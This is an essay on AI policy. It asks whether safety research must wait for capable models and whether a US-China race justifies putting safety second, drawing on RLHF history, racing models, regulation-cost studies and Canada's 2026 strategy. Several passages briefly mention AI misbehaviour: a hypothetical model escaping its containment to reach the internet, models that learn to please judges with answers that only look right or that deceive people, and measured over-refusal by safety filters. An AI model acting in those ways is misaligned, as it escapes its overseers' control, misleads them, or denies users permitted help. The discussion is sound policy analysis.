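The method that made chatbots useful began as safety research. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train a program to do things that people can recognise but cannot easily describe in code. A person watched two short clips of the program's behaviour and chose the better one. From many such choices, a second program, the reward model, learned to score each clip. If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the reward model predicts that a person will choose A 73% of the time, and a three-point lead raises this to 95%. The researchers then trained the first program to earn higher scores. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated robot had learned to do a backflip.

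Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). They started from GPT-3, a 2020 model that was good at continuing a text but often ignored what the user had asked for. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts. The contractors preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3's, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. ChatGPT, which used the same approach, appeared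 at the end of 2022.

This is a clear counterexample to the claim that safety research has to wait for the system it will protect. A comment under *Some background for reasoning about dual use alignment*, another LessWrong post, notes that Christiano worked on the method for the sake of alignment (making AI do what people intend) before profit-seeking researchers took it up. That research came before strong language models, though most of its benefit came once there was one to use the method on.

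The method also did not make the models safe in general. InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when users asked for it, because it was better at following instructions. A model trained to please its judges may also learn to give answers that only look right. The contractors' preferences were best at measuring usefulness, so someone who puts capability first could fairly call the result an advance in capability.

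### Formal verification

In formal verification, a mathematical proof shows that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers, whereas ordinary tests try only some inputs. A small, well-studied program called a proof checker confirms each step. The classic example is seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Klein and colleagues completed its proof in 2009 after about 20 person-years of work, some of which went into tools that later projects could reuse.

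Few companies can afford to prove security properties of their software. Strong language models could lower the cost by doing the laborious work of writing the proofs, which are quick to check. More companies could afford this if a model, supervised by a handful of engineers, could do it for a hundred software libraries in a few months.

The model's proofs would probably be narrower than the one for seL4. The seL4 team proved that the code does everything its specification requires, while a useful security proof may show only that a program never reads memory it should not. Comparing the 20 person-years spent on seL4 with the effort of verifying one library would therefore exaggerate the saving, though it could still be large.

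This possibility supports waiting. A software company that put off verification until such a model arrived would save a lot of money, although its customers would have to live with the bugs in the meantime. But the model would depend on proof checkers, which can reject an invalid proof no matter who wrote it, and these took logicians and computer scientists decades to develop. The proofs would also concern ordinary software, for which people can write specifications. Nobody has a comparable specification of what it means for a language model to be honest, and a stronger model cannot prove that a system meets a specification that people have yet to write.

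### Capability that people cannot safely use

People who have a capability may be unable to use it because they lack adequate safety measures. In the early 2010s, virologists worked on making highly lethal flu viruses transmissible between mammals. Parson recounts that some experts feared a catastrophic release, while others disputed the danger. The American government paused new funding for such experiments in October 2014 and lifted the pause only in December 2017, when it had a procedure for reviewing them.

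An AI developer could be in a similar position. Suppose a model in training gains unintended access to the internet, and the developer stops all training until its engineers find out how it happened. It would be hard to argue that the company had to wait for the incident before acting, because engineers can cut a training system off from the internet without knowing anything about the model inside it. However, they can't use strong models to look for holes in the containment until they have such models. A supporter of capability could add that a company with excellent engineers would solve the problem sooner.

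Other problems might last longer. If a developer could not control its strongest model, it might not release that model, and customers would get none of the benefit.

A government that counts on buying the next generation of models should allow for the possibility that its suppliers will not sell them.

### M-PESA

The telephone company Safaricom launched the mobile payment service M-PESA in Kenya in March 2007. Parliament passed the National Payment System Act in 2011, when M-PESA already had more than ten million customers, and detailed regulations followed in 2014. People who want governments to leave new technology alone cite M-PESA as a success that came before the rules. Wiaterek and colleagues cite it as a technology that succeeded because people trusted it.

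Both sides can cite M-Pesa because of the safeguards it had at launch. Customers' money went into a trust account at a commercial bank, separate from Safaricom's own funds. Customers had to show identification to register and approved payments with a PIN, and there were limits on how much they could hold or send. The Central Bank of Kenya reviewed the plans and issued a letter of no objection before the service opened. When commercial banks complained about their new rival, the finance ministry ordered an audit, which found the service sound in early 2009.

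The statute came late, but M-PESA had protection for the money, identity checks and official scrutiny early on. The central bank could also have stopped the launch by refusing its letter. M-PESA is good evidence that a country can at first do without a special law if a competent regulator already has some authority over the product, but it is not evidence that a country can do without safeguards.

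Safaricom also learned from a pilot that began in 2005. It was meant to let borrowers repay small loans by phone, but people used it to send money to one another, so the company redesigned the service around that. A detailed law written for loan repayments would not have suited the new service. Yet waiting to regulate did harm in a related business, phone-based lending. Such lenders multiplied in Kenya in the 2010s and many borrowers defaulted, but the central bank gained the power to license the lenders only at the end of 2021.

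The comparison with AI is limited. Regulators had known for centuries that a company may lose or steal its customers' deposits, so they knew what to require of Safaricom. An education ministry considering an AI tutor has much less experience to draw on.

### Choosing the order

Some writers hold that societies can choose which technologies come first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors in biotechnology and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

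In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg distinguishes safety technologies, which modify the dangerous technology, from defensive technologies, which leave it unchanged, and from substitutes, which do the same job with less risk. Solar power is a substitute for coal. Governments supported it when it was expensive, and its price fell by about 20% with every doubling of the number of panels shipped. Encryption that can withstand quantum computers is a more recent example. Cryptographers can study the threat from theory alone. They know that powerful quantum computers will break most of today's codes, so they are racing to replace those codes before such machines exist.

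Part of the appeal of protective technology is political. A single willing funder may be enough to get it built, whereas a ban fails if one country or company ignores it. Timing also matters within a project, because engineers often find that safety features added late do not work. In the 1960s the American government ordered electronic locks for its nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. The armed forces resented them, installation lagged for years, and Sandberg reports that someone may have set the codes to all zeros.

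One difficulty is telling which technologies reduce risk. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a shield against nuclear missiles. It looks defensive, but a country that feels safe behind it may be more willing to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended developing superintelligence early because it could help with other dangers, such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count it among the technologies that reduce risk. The answer is usually clear for technologies already in use, such as flame-retardant building materials, but differential technological development was meant for technologies whose effects lie far in the future.

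AI is a general-purpose technology, and Sandberg concedes that the approach works less well for such technologies, which have many unpredictable uses. Safety and capability are also difficult to advance separately. AI Safety Book's *What is differential technological development* explains that a more capable language model is better at avoiding harmful answers but may also be better at deceiving people. Similarly, training with human feedback made models easier to direct, but it also turned them into products that attracted hundreds of millions of users and a great deal of investment. Whether this made the world safer depends on how much sooner more dangerous models arrived as a result, which nobody has a good way to measure.

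Speeding up safety work may not be enough either. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that in some realistic scenarios people will lose control of AI unless developers slow down enough for alignment research to catch up. Readers who find such scenarios far-fetched will see little reason to accept the delay. Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop a technology with large commercial potential, but Nielsen replies that a lock on a front door is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. A middle course is to develop some kinds of AI before others. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues for this over a blanket ban, partly because industry would accept it more readily. Developers would bring forward AI that helps people make decisions, so that human judgement could keep up for longer.

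In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) say the approach requires the ability to foresee what a technology will do and the power to change when it arrives. They conclude that both are sometimes possible. Most governments can't change when the leading AI models arrive, but they can still decide whether their own researchers work on defences, and in what order their schools, hospitals and ministries adopt technologies.

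### Countries that buy their models

Much of the argument that safety work must come after capability does not apply to a country that buys its models, because the models exist before the country receives them. If the buyer knows too little about a model, that is a reason to ask for a trial and seldom a reason to postpone testing. The buyer may still lack the means to test the model, especially skilled staff and access to its inner workings, and may have to rely on tests done elsewhere.

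A health ministry buying an AI model faces the Collingridge dilemma. It has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, when it knows least about how the model will behave in its clinics. A year later it knows much more, but it has less bargaining power because its staff rely on the product and the supplier knows this. The ministry can prepare by writing into the contract a right to test the model, prompt notice of incidents, access to logs and a way to take its records to another supplier. It can write these clauses without predicting what will go wrong. A short contract and a small first deployment also make mistakes easier to correct.

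The ministry should also measure how its clinics perform before they start using the model, which it can do without AI. It should repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model's version.

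## Does international competition justify putting safety second?

A country that buys its models can protect itself through its contracts. The countries that build the leading models have a different worry, which is that a careful developer may lose to a careless one. The race argument turns this worry into a case for giving safety a lower priority. It grants that safety work could begin now, but holds that a country which gives it too much money, or too much power over releases, will fall behind. The argument depends on four premises:

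1. A lead in AI brings a lasting advantage.
2. Safety measures slow development.
3. The delay can cost a country its lead.
4. Losing the lead is worse than the added risk of doing without the measures.

### The American case for speed

JD Vance, the American vice-president, made the argument prominent at the Paris summit in February 2025. He had come to talk about opportunity, and said that the future of AI "will be won by building", from power plants to chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes his warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and his accusation that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armed forces and spy agencies and to spread propaganda.

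The White House states the first premise most plainly on its web page *AI Action Plan*: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the policy archive AGORA's copy of the plan, calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and tells federal agencies to find and repeal rules that needlessly hinder it.

Neither Vance nor the plan dismisses safety altogether. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) noted Vance's remark that safety concerns do not all "go out the window". The plan includes a research programme on understanding, controlling and hardening AI models, because the armed forces can hardly use a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. The plan's main objection is to rules. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech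 as a case for "permissionless innovation", in which firms may try things without first asking a regulator.

The best argument for putting safety second is that a country well ahead can stop to test a dangerous model, and other countries may have to accept the standards it sets. A country that is behind can do neither. Someone who fears AI can therefore still want their country to lead. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned the Senate of grave threats to national security within two or three years, and also argued that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. His conclusion could be right even though his company stood to gain from it.

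### How long a lead lasts

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, replies that leads in AI disappear too quickly to be worth sacrificing safety for. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion into Chinese AI.

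Knowledge spreads because researchers change jobs, companies publish their models, and the cost of a given level of performance falls fast. According to Abiri, the price of running a model of fixed quality fell 280-fold in two years. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched a leading American model in January 2025 after a training run that cost about $6 million, although its full development costs were probably much higher.

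Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026 and declared the gap "effectively closed". That figure compares scores and does not measure how long a rival will need to catch up. The research group Epoch AI measured the gap in time. It found that American developers have built every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models reached the same level seven months later on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

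More recent estimates of the gap are shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best public models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model. Claude Fable 5.1, an American model, had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that the companies may have reached these scores sooner with models they kept private, in which case the true gap is wider.

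The size of the gap also depends on the task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. But Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2% on a set of hacking tests in July 2026, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The gap may also grow again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months and blames export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

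The American lead is short, but it has lasted for years because the leader keeps advancing while followers catch up to its earlier position. In July 2024 the open-weight model Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind on Raschka's measure, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out in November 2026. Having a capability first is still valuable even though, as Abiri rightly argues, it soon spreads. With three months' notice of a new method of attack, a government could patch many of its own computers before others learned the method. And if AI speeds up AI research, as the AI Security Institute's staff believe it already does, a three-month lead could come to mean far more progress than it does today.

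A lead could also last for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the models. Customers who have organised their work around one company's software seldom switch, and whoever owns the most data centres can serve the most people. This is closer to what the White House means by an ecosystem. But an ecosystem depends on adoption, and the Action Plan itself lists distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk among the reasons hospitals and other large organisations are slow to adopt AI.

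### What safety measures cost

The second premise is true of some measures and false of others, and researchers have estimated several of the costs. Renda and colleagues (2021), in a study for the European Commission, forecast what the European Union's AI Act would add to the cost of a typical AI system that takes €170,000 to develop. If the law classed the system as high-risk, its maker would spend about €29,000, or 17%, to meet the requirements on data, documentation, user information, human oversight and accuracy. A firm without a quality management system would need another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the law, applied the 17% to all spending on AI and forecast a total cost of €31 billion over five years. Some of the Commission study's researchers objected that most systems are not high-risk, and that the 17% applies only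 to firms that were not already taking any of these precautions.

Economists have studied what happened after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new apps in the following quarters. In their model, consumers lost about a third of the benefit they had got from apps, not counting any gain in privacy. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared young European technology firms with American ones. The number of European venture deals fell by about 18% relative to the United States, and the average deal raised about 40% less. The study covers only the first months, when investors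 were most uncertain about what the law would require.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2021) examines a different burden, the many additional labour rules that French firms must obey once they have 50 employees. Firms just below that size were markedly less likely to innovate, apparently because a successful invention would have made them grow past the limit. The paper estimates that the rules act like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5% to 6%. Most of the loss was in small improvements, since a firm with a radical invention has reason to grow anyway.

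These costs are substantial, but they fall mainly on small firms, which do not train the leading models. A compliance bill of €300,000 may ruin a start-up but is negligible for a company that spends billions on data centres. The studies are therefore better evidence that badly designed rules weaken a country's wider technology industry than that safety rules would make it lose the lead in AI. Abiri gives a similar example from banking. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share.

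Developers of leading models can also lose some capability when they train for safety. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues trained reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, to refuse harmful requests. The models became safer but worse at reasoning, and training on curt refusals did more damage than training on refusals that gave reasons. The size of the loss depends heavily on the method. In *STAR-1* (2025), Wang and colleagues used only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and safety scores rose by 40% on average while reasoning scores fell by 1.1%.

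Some safeguards check a model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, tested filters that look for attempts to obtain dangerous information, such as instructions for chemical weapons. Running the model with the filters took 23.7% more computing power, and it refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a version that took about 1% more computing power and refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. The extra computing power fell because researchers had worked on reducing it, which would not have happened if Anthropic had put the filters off until they needed little computing power.

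### The Porter hypothesis

Some economists think that regulation can pay for itself. The management scholar Michael Porter proposed in the early 1990s that strict but flexible environmental rules push firms to find better ways of working, and that the savings can exceed the cost of compliance. For example, a factory that has to cut its solvent emissions may find that it was wasting solvent and can save money by using less.

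The hypothesis has a weak version, in which rules lead firms to innovate, and a strong version, in which the innovation leaves them more profitable than before. There is good evidence for the weak version but little for the strong one. *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (Lanoie and colleagues, 2011) surveyed about 4,200 factories in seven rich countries. Factories under stricter rules did more environmental research, but the gains from that research did not make up for the direct cost of the rules. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017), a review, found that the effects on competitiveness are generally small, which counts against predictions of either ruin or profit.

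Abiri relies heavily on the hypothesis and sometimes overstates the evidence. He cites Cohen and Tubb's 2018 meta-analysis as confirmation that environmental rules "consistently" drive innovation, but their results were mixed, and benefits were more likely to appear in regions and countries than in individual firms. He also presents a survey of investors as early evidence about AI regulation, although it was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

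Other examples are more useful because they show what makes oversight slow. In America, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let regulators charge companies fees and required them to meet deadlines. Much of the earlier delay had come from a shortage of reviewers. In Britain, financial start-ups that tested products in the Financial Conduct Authority's supervised "sandbox" raised 15% more money. But a sandbox relaxes some rules for selected firms, so its success is also evidence that the ordinary rules were a burden.

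For AI, the Porter hypothesis is at best an analogy. A company that examines its model closely may find faults that would have annoyed customers, and training with human feedback did make models more useful. But testing a model for biological weapons risks and finding none doesn't save the developer money. The benefit goes to the public, so a company may do too little of this testing unless a rule requires it.

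### Can delay lose the lead?

If safety work takes 5% of a country's research effort and slows its progress by 5%, while its rival keeps its old pace, the country loses about 18 days a year. A lead of 93 days would then last about five years. With a 25% slowdown, it would be gone in about a year. The third premise is therefore plausible if safety work slows progress a lot but weak if the slowdown is small, at least over the few years for which anyone can plan.

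Unlike a permanent slowdown, a month of testing before release delays a model by a month without necessarily delaying the next one, which the developer can train in the meantime. The company can also use the new model in its own research during testing, unless internal use is itself the danger. Longer delays can matter more. Abiri reports that Chinese regulators delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by roughly six months in 2023 while they completed its security assessment. Six months is twice the current American lead over the best open-weight model.

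China also regulates its AI developers, which counts against the picture of a careful America and a reckless China. Since 2023 it has required developers to register public chatbots and submit to security assessments, and by March 2025 it had registered 346 services. Beijing softened the rules before they took effect by dropping a general licensing requirement, which observers saw as support for the industry. Chinese officials also talk about AI as a contest, and much of what the rules demand is political censorship, which does little to make a model safe in other ways. Still, if China accepts delays of its own, an American delay of the same length does not change which country is ahead.

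Other things affect the American lead over China far more than testing does. If Ahmed is right about the effect of export controls, the United States can widen its lead without dropping any safety measures. Abiri doubts that the controls work and cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no harm to innovation, but that study covered the companies affected by the controls, not the gap between the best American and Chinese models. Security against theft is a safety measure that also protects the lead directly, because a thief who copies a model's parameters avoids the whole cost of training it. Abiri notes that an intruder obtained details of OpenAI's internal work in 2023.

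The premise is most convincing for individual companies. Several American developers release new models within weeks of one another, so a company that tests for a month while the others do not may lose customers. A rule that applies to all of them removes that disadvantage except against foreign competitors, who are further behind.

### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models how much safety competitors would give up in a race to build powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s builds the AI first, and its s is the probability that the AI is safe. If the AI is safe, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much a team minds another team winning.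 If the AI is unsafe, every team gets 0.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that one leads by d. When the leader chooses a safety level of s, its rival can overtake it only by choosing s − d or less. Overtaking therefore gives the rival an expected payoff of at most s − d, and staying behind gives it s(1 − e). The rival prefers to overtake if

s − d > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > d/e

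The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most d/e, its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is only 0.5, it can choose 0.6, which lowers the chance to 40%. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

The defenders of the race argument are right that a bigger lead makes the world safer in this model, but only because the leader uses that lead to work on safety. A country that uses every gain to go even faster doesn't get this benefit. The model also gives a reason to be careful with hostile language, since anything that raises enmity lowers the level of safety that both sides can maintain.

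If both teams' capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1, the formula gives an average risk of 67%. The risk drops to 23% if capabilities range from 0 to 4, because the gap in skill is then usually too large for cutting corners to change the winner. Armstrong and colleagues found that additional teams can increase the danger, and were surprised to find that information can too. Teams that know exactly how close they are have more reason to cut corners than teams that are guessing.

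The model has a single finish line, and it omits any government that could impose rules on both teams and any safety work that also makes AI more capable. In the actual contest, the lead has changed several times and nobody has dropped out yet.

### Two countries, with numbers

A simpler example, with illustrative numbers, shows how the fourth premise works. Two equally capable countries each decide whether to be careful or to hurry. Leading is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and a catastrophe leaves both with 0. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of leading, which is worth 7 on average. If only one hurries, it is certain to lead. Each country that hurries adds an independent risk of catastrophe.

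| Choices | Risk of 10% from each country that hurries | Risk of 35% | Risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 7 each | 7 each | 7 each |
| One hurries, the other is careful | 9.0 for the one that hurries, 3.6 for the other | 6.5 and 2.6 | 5.0 and 2.0 |
| Both hurry | 5.7 each | 3.0 each | 1.8 each |

When the risk is 10%, each country does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. Hurrying gives it 9.0 instead of 7 if its rival is careful, and 5.7 instead of 3.6 if its rival also hurries. Both countries therefore hurry and get 5.7 each, although both would have got 7 if they had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what the race argument assumes.

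At 50%, the shared harm reverses the result. A country that hurries gets 5.0 instead of 7 if its rival is careful, and 1.8 instead of 2.0 if its rival also hurries. Being careful is now in each country's own interest, whatever the other does.

At 35%, neither country gains by hurrying if its rival is careful, but a country that expects its rival to hurry does better to hurry too. Trust and inspection therefore matter a great deal. Until someone can reliably check what the major AI powers are doing, each may assume the worst. Knowing how careful a rival is helps here, whereas knowing how capable it is increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

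The result depends heavily on how bad it is to come second. If second place is worth 4, hurrying past a careful rival is worthwhile as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 30%. If it is worth 8, the limit falls to 10%. If it is worth 0, so that defeat is as bad as catastrophe, the limit rises to 50%, and a country should match a hurrying rival at any risk below 100%. Much of the political disagreement is about the value of second place. People who expect a rival's victory to mean permanent domination put it near zero, while those who expect to catch up within months put it much higher.

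The evidence that leads are short weakens the first premise. It also weakens the fourth, because a country that loses a short lead has lost little. Defenders of the argument can keep both premises only if they believe that some future lead will be decisive, for instance because an AI that improves itself pulls away from all the others. But developers have the most reason to fear losing control of such systems, so the risk in the table would rise along with the value of the lead.

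How much harm the two countries would share depends on the danger. A badly tested medical chatbot hurts patients where doctors use it, while a model that helps people make pathogens, or that escapes human control, threatens every country. Downloadable models also spread harm across borders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a leading Chinese open-weight model that was only months behind the best American models in ability but far behind them in safety. It also points out that no developer can enforce safeguards on a model once people have downloaded it. A supporter of the race argument could rightly reply that American caution will not stop such models, but that is a reason to spend more on defences against them, not to release equally unsafe American models.

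### How security arguments change the accepted risk

The table assumes that both countries know the risk. In practice, someone has to estimate it and decide how much is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that talk of an arms race has shifted both decisions to the companies that sell AI and lowered the standard for acceptable risk.

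Their main comparison is with Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found formal risk analysis. Starr supported the bombing of Japan and worked through the nuclear arms race, but still wanted explicit limits on the dangers of nuclear power. He proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level that people accept in daily life, and a design target at least a thousand times lower. He also thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and leave the public and its representatives to decide how much of it to accept.

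Engineers still use numerical limits of this kind. An emergency shut-off at the lowest of four standard safety levels may fail between 1% and 10% of the time when it is needed. At the highest level, it may fail at most once in 10,000 times. Khlaaf and Myers West find no comparable limits in the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies. In these frameworks, the companies promise to prevent "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what counts as one or how small the chance of it must be.

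They describe the change as a gradual redefinition of words. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, measured against an existing limit. Google DeepMind's framework uses the term for a process that helps set the limit. Similarly, aviation authorities certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, while AI companies offer scores on general tests as evidence that a model is fit for military work. An officer who reads that a model has passed red teaming and has a safety case may wrongly believe that it has met the usual military standards.

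Khlaaf and Myers West expect that putting safety second will damage the security it is supposed to protect. An army that builds on a commercial model takes on its weaknesses, which may include false material planted by an enemy in the training data. The chief information officer of the US Navy has warned that such models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against their operational use. Lower standards may also affect civilians, because power companies and police forces borrow from military practice.

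Khlaaf and Myers West explain well how standards could slip, but they do not measure how far standards have slipped. Measuring this would require comparing the failure rates that a defence ministry accepted before and after it began to worry about a race. The nuclear precedent is also less reassuring than they suggest, because the weapons programme often lacked the strict limits placed on civilian reactors. The plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State released radioactive iodine over nearby farms in the 1940s and 1950s, and in 1990 Congress voted to compensate people who had fallen ill downwind of the Nevada bomb tests. This history is stronger evidence for their fear that rivalry lowers standards than for their hope that it need not.

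Their doubts about what AI can do have held up less well, as American models' 76.2% average on hacking tests suggests. They also regard talk of existential risk as speculation that helps companies avoid ordinary engineering, whereas Armstrong and colleagues start from that risk. The two works still agree that competitors will accept dangers they would refuse without competition. If stronger models are more dangerous when they fail, numerical limits become more urgent.

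### Which countries are in the race

The race argument applies to countries that could win or lose the lead in AI, which at present are the United States and China. American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and their closest followers are mostly Chinese. For these two governments, the first and third premises have some force, and whether the fourth holds depends on how they judge the risk and each other.

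Britain, Canada, Brazil and South Korea have no lead to protect. In the example above, a third country with no chance of winning gets the value of second place if the race ends well and nothing if it ends in catastrophe. Cutting its own safety work cannot improve either outcome, but it can make local accidents more likely. At most, such a country can supply its preferred side with chips, electricity, data or talent, and it can do so while still testing the models its hospitals use.

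Some middle powers lead in a narrower field. The Netherlands, for example, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips and could reasonably worry about losing that position. But rules for chatbots hardly slow the production of those machines, so the second premise would need separate evidence.

Middle powers compete with one another for companies and investors, and this is often what their ministers mean by a race. In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, 43% of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Founders who consider moving may not move, and they also complained about access to capital and skilled staff. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, likewise attributes Europe's weakness in technology mostly to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration rules and rigid labour markets. The studies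 of the GDPR and of French labour law are still a fair warning to these countries. They support exempting small firms from the costliest paperwork and phasing in duties so that they don't all apply as soon as a firm hires its fiftieth employee.

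## What counts as deprioritising safety, and which national strategies do it

Governments that compete for investors also have to reassure voters, so nearly every national AI strategy promises both speed and safety. These promises are weak evidence of which one a government would give up if it had to choose, and its budgets, deadlines and laws are stronger evidence.

Deprioritising safety means putting it behind capability in funding, timing, legal force or the power to stop a deployment. Each of these can serve as a test of a national strategy.

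### The four tests

The money test compares what a government spends on safety with what it spends on capability over the same years. A low share for safety is only a warning sign, because safety spending goes mostly to salaries and capability spending mostly to chips and buildings. C$50 million would pay 50 researchers C$200,000 a year each for five years, enough for a respectable institute. It would also buy about a thousand AI chips at US$35,000 each, far too few to train a leading model. A share that falls from one budget to the next is stronger evidence that a government is deprioritising safety than a low share in a single year.

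The date test should compare the date when a protection becomes enforceable with the date when the related capability programme starts. Protections may become enforceable years after ministers announce them. The comparison is fair only for safety work that could have begun earlier.

Safety measures range in legal force from speeches and voluntary codes, through duties without penalties, to duties backed by substantial fines. Capability goals are seldom binding either, and ministers face no legal penalty for missing an adoption target. But a government must pay for a data centre once it has signed the contract, so many capability measures have more force than a voluntary safety code.

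The last test is whether any public body can keep an AI system off the market or take it out of use, and whether it has ever done so. The power may come from a law that isn't about AI. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to block ChatGPT for about four weeks, a power that someone reading only Italy's AI strategy would have missed.

A country that fails these tests has given safety a lower priority, which may still be a defensible choice.

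### Canada

Canada's example shows that a strategy's wording is weak evidence of whether it puts safety second. In June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney launched AI for All, set out in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026). The government calls trust the strategy's "north star" and safety "the most fundamental form of trust". Like DSIT in Britain, it argues that safety speeds up adoption.

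The argument relies partly on a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI and 44th for training and literacy. The government concludes that low literacy and low trust are the "binding constraints" on adoption. But it also cites a Statistics Canada finding that 78% of firms without AI do not see how it would benefit their goods or services. Making AI safer would not by itself give those firms a use for it.

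In the strategy, the government promises C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which tracks risks, does research and evaluates models. The sums it says it will invest add up to about C$2.36 billion, so the institute gets about 2%. A programme that helps businesses adopt AI through regional agencies gets ten times as much as the institute, and one that helps artists use AI also gets C$50 million.

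Accounts differ on how much of the money is new. Riehl (2026), in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*, describes the institute's share as a top-up. CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026), a reprint of a Globe and Mail article, describes the entire total as new spending. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) gives a figure of more than C$2 billion and says the strategy mixes new measures with ones already announced.

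In *An Industrial Strategy for AI*, the public affairs firm Counsel traced each item to its origin and found only about C$1 billion of new money. It attributes the institute's C$50 million to the 2024 budget. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* on the institute confirms that the institute started with C$50 million over five years from that budget. The government has therefore either doubled the institute's funding or announced the same money twice. The result also depends on which total is used.

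| What to count | Total | Share for the safety institute |
|---|---|---|
| The sums that the government says it will invest | C$2.36 billion | 2.1% |
| Every item to which Counsel gives an amount, including older programmes | C$6.53 billion | 0.8% |
| Only the items that Counsel classes as new | C$0.95 billion | None, since Counsel counts the C$50 million as old |

These shares leave out some safety spending. The government also promised to renew funding for work on AI standards, without giving an amount, and its new laws will require a regulator. In November 2026 it proposed financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity, along with funding for digital regulation and AI governance, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026).

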